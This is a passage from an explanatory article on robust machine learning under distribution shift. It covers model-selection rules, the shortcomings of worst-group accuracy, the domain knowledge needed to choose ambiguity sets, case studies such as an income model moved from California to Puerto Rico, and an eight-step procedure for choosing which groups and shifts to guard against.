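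Mussard and colleagues suggest that seeing each class in many styles teaches a network to ignore style. Zheng and Teng similarly argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large differences between training domains can improve ordinary training. But adding styles also weakens the misleading clue in the experiment. If each class keeps all its images in its main style and 10% of them in each other style, the main style holds 91% of the class's images when there are two styles (1/1.1), but only 48% when there are 12 (1/2.1). Ordinary training may therefore have caught up partly because there was less bias to correct.

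### Choosing a model without group labels

Training with different settings and stopping points produces many candidate models, and the rule for choosing among them can matter as much as the training method. Yang and colleagues tested several rules on six datasets. For each rule, the table shows how far the chosen model's worst-group accuracy fell below the best candidate's.

| Rule for choosing the model | Average shortfall | CheXpert | CelebA |
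|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Highest accuracy averaged equally over classes | 2.7 points | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Highest AUROC | 8.4 points | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Highest average accuracy | 15.0 points | 30.9 | 18.6 |

None of these rules uses group labels. Choosing models by average accuracy reduced performance by far more than the 4.6 points that Group DRO gained on average across the 12 datasets, so a bad rule can erase the benefit of a good method. If 90% of patients are ill, a model that calls everyone ill has an average accuracy of 90% but never recognises a healthy patient. Worst-class accuracy reveals this failure because it is zero for such a model.

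Worst-class accuracy is less useful when the neglected group is a small part of a class. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a model can recognise the blond class well while missing most blond men. This may be why the shortfall was larger on CelebA. Group labels still help in such cases, and recent methods such as ProME, by Wang and colleagues, use them to choose the final model.

When a model will be used in a new place, labelled data from the original place may not be enough to choose a good one. Liu and colleagues tried three rules for choosing income models in California: average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the smallest gap between groups. Which rule they used made no significant difference to accuracy in Puerto Rico. Choosing with labelled data from Puerto Rico substantially improved DRO and the tree ensembles, but did little for the methods designed for rare classes.

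### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

When groups are defined partly by their label, worst-group accuracy measures the share of a group's cases that a model recognises, but not precision, the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. In several datasets, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision for any class.

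Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A is right about 60% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, so it correctly flags 60 patients and wrongly flags 45. Model B is right about 80% of both, so it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180. B's worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher, but only 31% of the patients it flags are ill, compared with 57% for A. A hospital with few staff to check flagged patients might reasonably prefer A.

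Worst-group accuracy also becomes unstable when there are many small groups, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, and each group has 30 test cases, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 72% with four groups and 59% with 144. On some of the harder datasets that Mussard and colleagues tested, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for most methods, which made the methods hard to tell apart even though their average accuracy was still fairly high.

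One proposal is to choose settings by the average accuracy of the several worst groups instead of the single worst one, so that a few unlucky test cases have less influence on the choice. With many groups, this led to models with higher worst-group accuracy in the final test. However, the average can look acceptable even when accuracy for one group is very low, so developers who use this rule still need to check each group separately, with enough test cases in each.

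## Why does choosing which shifts to guard against take domain knowledge?

A robust training method protects only against the shifts in its ambiguity set, and the source data cannot show which shifts belong there. That has to come from the target, or from people who know how the target differs. Newer tools can find affected groups and supply some background facts, but most still need labelled target records and someone to interpret the results.

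### Two targets that fit the same source

Suppose that 80% of degree holders in the source earn more than $50,000, and that a developer will use the model in one of two places, East or West. The same kinds of people live in both, but 80% of degree holders earn that much in East and only 20% in West. If the model predicts "above" for a random share a of degree holders, its accuracy on them is

East: 0.2 + 0.6 × a

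West: 0.8 − 0.6 × a.

The two figures always add up to one, so the model loses in West whatever it gains in East. More source data would not help, because the source looks the same whichever place the developer is targeting. Unlabelled records from the target would not help either, because the features are the same in both places. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, therefore call it impossible to generalise to a completely unknown domain.

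Few real places differ this sharply, but milder differences are common. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. In parts of the South "coke" can mean any soft drink, while elsewhere it usually means a cola, so the right translation of the word depends on where the speaker lives.

Every training method assumes something about the target. Ordinary training assumes that the target resembles the source. Group DRO assumes that only the shares of the listed groups will change, and methods restricted to causal features assume that causes work the same way everywhere. *Mixed-Feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the ambiguity set as a way to express prior knowledge about the distribution, but according to Namkoong, researchers choose it mostly for mathematical convenience.

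### Sets that are too small or too large

Suppose the developer wants to predict a probability for degree holders, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for "above", 0 for "below"). Each ambiguity set is a range of possible rates of high earners. The table shows the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss for each of four such sets.

| Rates guarded against | Prediction | Loss in East | Loss in West |
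|---|---|---|---|
| 80% only | 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 70% to 90% | 70% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% to 30% | 30% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The range from 70% to 90% raises the loss only slightly in East but hardly helps in West, because the real shift lies far outside it. The range from 0% to 100% covers every possibility, but it leads to a prediction of 50%, which gives no information about anyone's income. Only the last range works well in West, where the lowest possible loss is 0.16. To choose it, the developer would have to know that wages there are low.

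A developer can also guard only against changes in a few chosen features. Namkoong tried this with income models and with a public insurance model moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. He guarded against changes in the features that had shifted most, but the results still varied a lot depending on which features he selected.

Lists of known groups have a similar problem, because each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes define 1,024 groups, so a training set of 20,000 records has fewer than 20 per group on average. Splitting each group by a yes-or-no label makes 2,048 groups, with fewer than ten records each on average. Using only three of the ten attributes leaves eight groups, but there are 120 ways to choose the three, and none of those choices includes an attribute that nobody recorded.

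### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues studied a case where the obvious groups were the wrong ones. They trained an income model on 20,000 Californians and used it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy fell by 10.3 points, mostly because of a Y|X-shift.

Researchers often group census records by sex and race. The four groups that combine sex with white or non-white have similar shares in both places. White men, for example, make up 33% of the Californian records and 35% of the Puerto Rican ones. Only 4.7% of the records in one place would have to change group for the two mixes to match. Even if the model's accuracy differed by 20 points between the groups it predicts best and worst, this difference in mix could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Group DRO with these groups would therefore have guarded against a very small shift.

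To find out where the link between features and income had changed, the researchers used a procedure that needs labelled records from both places:

1. Weight the records so that the two places have the same mix of features, as in DISDE.
2. Train one model on the weighted Californian records and another on the weighted Puerto Rican ones.
3. For each record, compute the difference between the two models' predictions.
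4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts this difference from the features. Each branch describes a kind of person, and the branch with the largest difference shows where the link changed most.

With XGBoost, this branch contained college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With a neural network, it contained college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35.5 hours a week, and occupation was not one of the criteria.

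Neither tree used language, because the dataset had no column for it. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs depend on communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. They went back to the original census survey, found a question about English ability and added the answers as a feature. When they retrained on Californians alone, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for all 22 algorithms they tried.

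The same column did not significantly improve the income model's predictions in South Dakota. English is the main language there too, so a change in language skills probably didn't cause the model's errors.

To test what a small target sample could add, Liu and colleagues also gave five ordinary methods 250 labelled Puerto Rican records, drawn either at random or only from the branch that the tree had identified. Records from that branch improved accuracy more than randomly drawn ones. In further tests, samples of 100 to 300 from the branch consistently helped. However, the count of 250 leaves out the labelled Puerto Rican records already used to find the branch. Liu and colleagues also warn that concentrating data collection on one group can threaten its members' privacy.

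### What else could explain the improvement?

Liu and colleagues call the case a heuristic "vignette" rather than a rigorous scientific analysis. They tested one explanation they already found plausible, and others would also fit the tree. For example, pay for full-time professional women might differ between the two places for reasons unrelated to language.

The English column could also improve predictions without language being the cause of lower incomes. Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, so a model trained on their data will predict lower incomes for many Puerto Ricans. Those predictions will often be right because wages in Puerto Rico are lower. A better test would compare people in the two places who have the same English ability, schooling and occupation. If their rates of high earnings still differed widely, the column would be mostly a marker for place.

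It would have helped even more to know a much simpler fact, that 89.4% of Puerto Rican workers in the study's data earned less than the threshold, compared with 58.9% of Californians. A model that predicted "below" for everyone in Puerto Rico would therefore be almost ten percentage points more accurate there than XGBoost with the English column. It would be useless for finding high earners, but a developer who knew the 89.4% figure would have seen at once that the Californian model predicted too many high earners.

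Domain knowledge can also mislead. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, discussed earlier, models did worse when researchers limited them to the features they most strongly believed to be causes. It seems safer to use domain knowledge to add features and test them than to remove features.

### Reading group scores with causal graphs

Developers often choose which groups to protect by comparing a model's scores across groups, but equal scores don't show whether a better model is possible for one of them. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of two groups. That may be the best any model could do on both. But if the second group's cases are easier and a good model could reach 95% on them, the current model is 15 points less accurate on that group than it could be.

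Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to interpret comparisons between groups. The arrows might run from schooling and occupation to earnings in an income model, and from the disease to its symptoms in a diagnostic model. Further links show whether groups differ in their features, in how common the outcome is, or in how one depends on the other.

The graph shows what to hold constant when comparing groups. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of clear cases and 30% of borderline ones, in both groups. If 80% of group A's cases are clear but only 20% of group B's cases are, the model's error rate is 10% for A and 25% for B. Weighting the whole population to match B's mix of cases also gives 25%, so the mix explains B's higher error rate.

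Matching features in this way works under covariate shift if the model doesn't use group membership. Under label shift, the developer should match on the outcome, comparing ill people with ill people and healthy people with healthy people. Matching on the wrong variable can leave a gap that looks like a defect in the model.

The model may still be poor even if the gap disappears. In the example, the 30% error rate on borderline cases might be unavoidable, or it might be high because the training data contained too few of them, and the re-weighted comparison has the same result either way.

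Pfohl and colleagues applied these comparisons to the census tasks on income and public insurance, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. In the insurance task, giving the model each person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features generally didn't explain the gaps in performance. In the income task, group membership improved predictions less, and features explained more of the gaps. The same groups can therefore matter much more for one outcome than for another, even in the same survey.

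Selection bias is harder to detect. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, but half of the ill people in one group never see a doctor, so the records miss them. For every 1,000 people in that group, the records contain 50 ill people and 900 healthy ones, a rate of 5.3%. A model that fits these records perfectly will understate the group's risk by almost half. Testing it on the same records won't reveal the error, so only someone who knows who gets to see a doctor could detect it. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using knowledge of how the data arose to decide what to hold constant.

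### Can the data find the affected groups?

The best argument against relying on experts is that they may overlook a group that an automatic search would find. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents such a search, called SHIFT. It first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost too much accuracy because of an X-shift or a Y|X-shift. If so, it tests which features could account for the loss. SHIFT finds a candidate subgroup in one part of the data and tests it on the rest, so a chance pattern is unlikely to pass.

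SHIFT found a fault in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. In one subgroup, which made up 42% of patients at the new hospital, accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The tests for both kinds of shift pointed to the recorded number of emergency visits, so the researchers suspected that this column meant different things at the two hospitals. They found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the subgroup's loss from X-shift was no longer statistically significant.

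The search identified the column, but people had to investigate how each hospital had produced it. Experts also have to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter. A hospital might tolerate a five-point loss if it meant extra phone calls, but not if it meant missed diagnoses. The method also needs outcomes from the target, and it can miss small subgroups. In one simulation, it detected a Y|X-shift limited to a subgroup in only 56% of datasets.

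A second test used the public insurance task and a move from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT identified demographic features, while an earlier method identified employment. For the same pair of states, Namkoong found the largest shift in how coverage depended on income. Updating the model only for the subgroup and features that SHIFT had identified raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it for everyone on all the features gave 0.73. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap, so the targeted update may not be better.

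Someone who knew US health policy could have suggested a cause that none of these columns records. In 2016 Louisiana extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to most adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. Nebraska did so only in October 2020. In the 2018 records used by Liu and colleagues, one adult could qualify for Medicaid while another, equally poor, did not, solely because they lived in different states. This would fit the shift Namkoong found in the role of income, though confirming it would require comparing people on either side of the eligibility limit.

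Another method, *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the shares of subgroups, without using any outcomes. Suppose a bank's model approves 20% of applicants without jobs, 60% of employed applicants with low incomes and 90% of other employed applicants. If employed people rise from 50% to 70% of applicants, and the share of employed applicants with low incomes falls from 50% to 30%, the approval rate rises from 47.5% to 62.7%.

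Employment accounts for 11.0 points of the 15.2-point rise if we change it first and 12.2 points if we change income first. ShapShift uses the average over all orders, known as the Shapley value, which is 11.6 points for employment and 3.6 for income.

Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between state-year combinations in census data. On average, changes in subgroup shares explained more than 94% of the change in predictions. But like other methods that use no outcomes from the target, ShapShift cannot detect a Y|X-shift. A bank could use it to learn why approvals rose, but not whether the new borrowers will repay.

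### Can a language model supply the missing context?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about places and occupations, and what they learn from it might make up for some missing columns. Zeng and colleagues tested this idea on the 7,650 pairs of states mentioned earlier. They turned each census record into sentences of the form "The [feature] is [value]", added a description of the task, and converted the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers with a language model. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings from the source state. In some versions, they added a second embedding made from Wikipedia's description of the state's economy.

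The comparison of methods covered only pairs where the best method led by more than one point. Without further training on the target, the embeddings came first in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public insurance. With fine-tuning on 32 labelled target records, the figures were 86%, 86% and 56%. On the insurance task, fine-tuning improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 worst. The Wikipedia text added 1.4 points on average.

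The method still needed labels from the target. Even the version without fine-tuning used 32 labelled target records to choose its settings. With 64 labelled records, Zeng and colleagues got better results on two of the three tasks by using half for fine-tuning than by using them all to choose settings. They say finding the best background text takes considerable effort. A page about a state's economy may not mention its Medicaid rules, so someone has to realise those rules matter.

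These results come from 2024. The language models available in late 2026 contain more knowledge and can search for such rules. A developer could ask one to list the differences between two states and suggest columns to add. This would reduce the work for human experts, but the suggestions would still need testing against target data, as the English column did.

Broader pretraining may also reduce the need to choose shifts in advance. Namkoong argues that in image recognition, larger training sets have improved robustness where special algorithms have not. But collecting data is expensive, so developers still must decide which data to collect. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, find that unobserved variables can distort both the training and the evaluation of language models, and that established methods address only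 the observed part of a shift.

When a model is pretrained on artificial data, researchers have to choose which shifts to guard against before pretraining begins. In 2024, *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* introduced a version of TabPFN for shifts over time, pretrained on artificial datasets, and the researchers had to decide what kinds of change those datasets should contain. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* builds substitute tests from source data when no target records are available, but someone still has to choose which properties of the data to vary.

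### A procedure for choosing groups and shifts

Imagine that in 2018 an agency in Louisiana wants to use the Nebraskan insurance model to find people without public coverage and help them apply. It could choose what to guard against in eight steps:

1. State the harm from each kind of error. If the model wrongly predicts that someone has coverage, that person gets no help. If it wrongly predicts that they don't, the agency wastes a letter. The most important measure is therefore the share of uncovered people whom the model finds, and the agency should check it in every group.
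2. Ask people who know both states what differs. Benefits staff would mention the Medicaid rules. Others might mention wages, employers' insurance or the way the survey records coverage.
3. Translate each answer into a group and a type of shift. The Medicaid rules suggest a Y\|X-shift among poor adults without children or a disability. A larger share of poor adults would be a change of mix.
4. Match each shift to a remedy. Weighting or Group DRO can handle a new mix of recorded groups. A changed rule calls for a new column or target labels, and a column with a changed meaning needs correcting at its origin.
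5. Keep only as many groups as the data can support. Two yes-or-no attributes, such as being below the Medicaid income limit and having children, give four groups. With 100 uncovered people in each, a measured share of 80% has a standard error of four points, which is enough to reveal a ten-point loss but not a three-point one.
6. Before looking at the results, decide how small a group and how small a loss would still matter. Otherwise it is tempting to choose limits that the model happens to meet.
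7. Collect a random labelled sample from Louisiana and divide it in two. Use one half to check the suspected shifts, to search for groups that nobody listed, and to adapt the model.
8. Use the other half to compare the adapted model with ordinary training, group by group. Include the groups that the remedy was not meant to help, because retraining for everyone can make predictions worse for some of them.

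The agency would need to repeat the procedure when the rules change. Even in Nebraska, a model trained on 2018 records would have needed new labels after October 2020, when many poor adults there became eligible for Medicaid.
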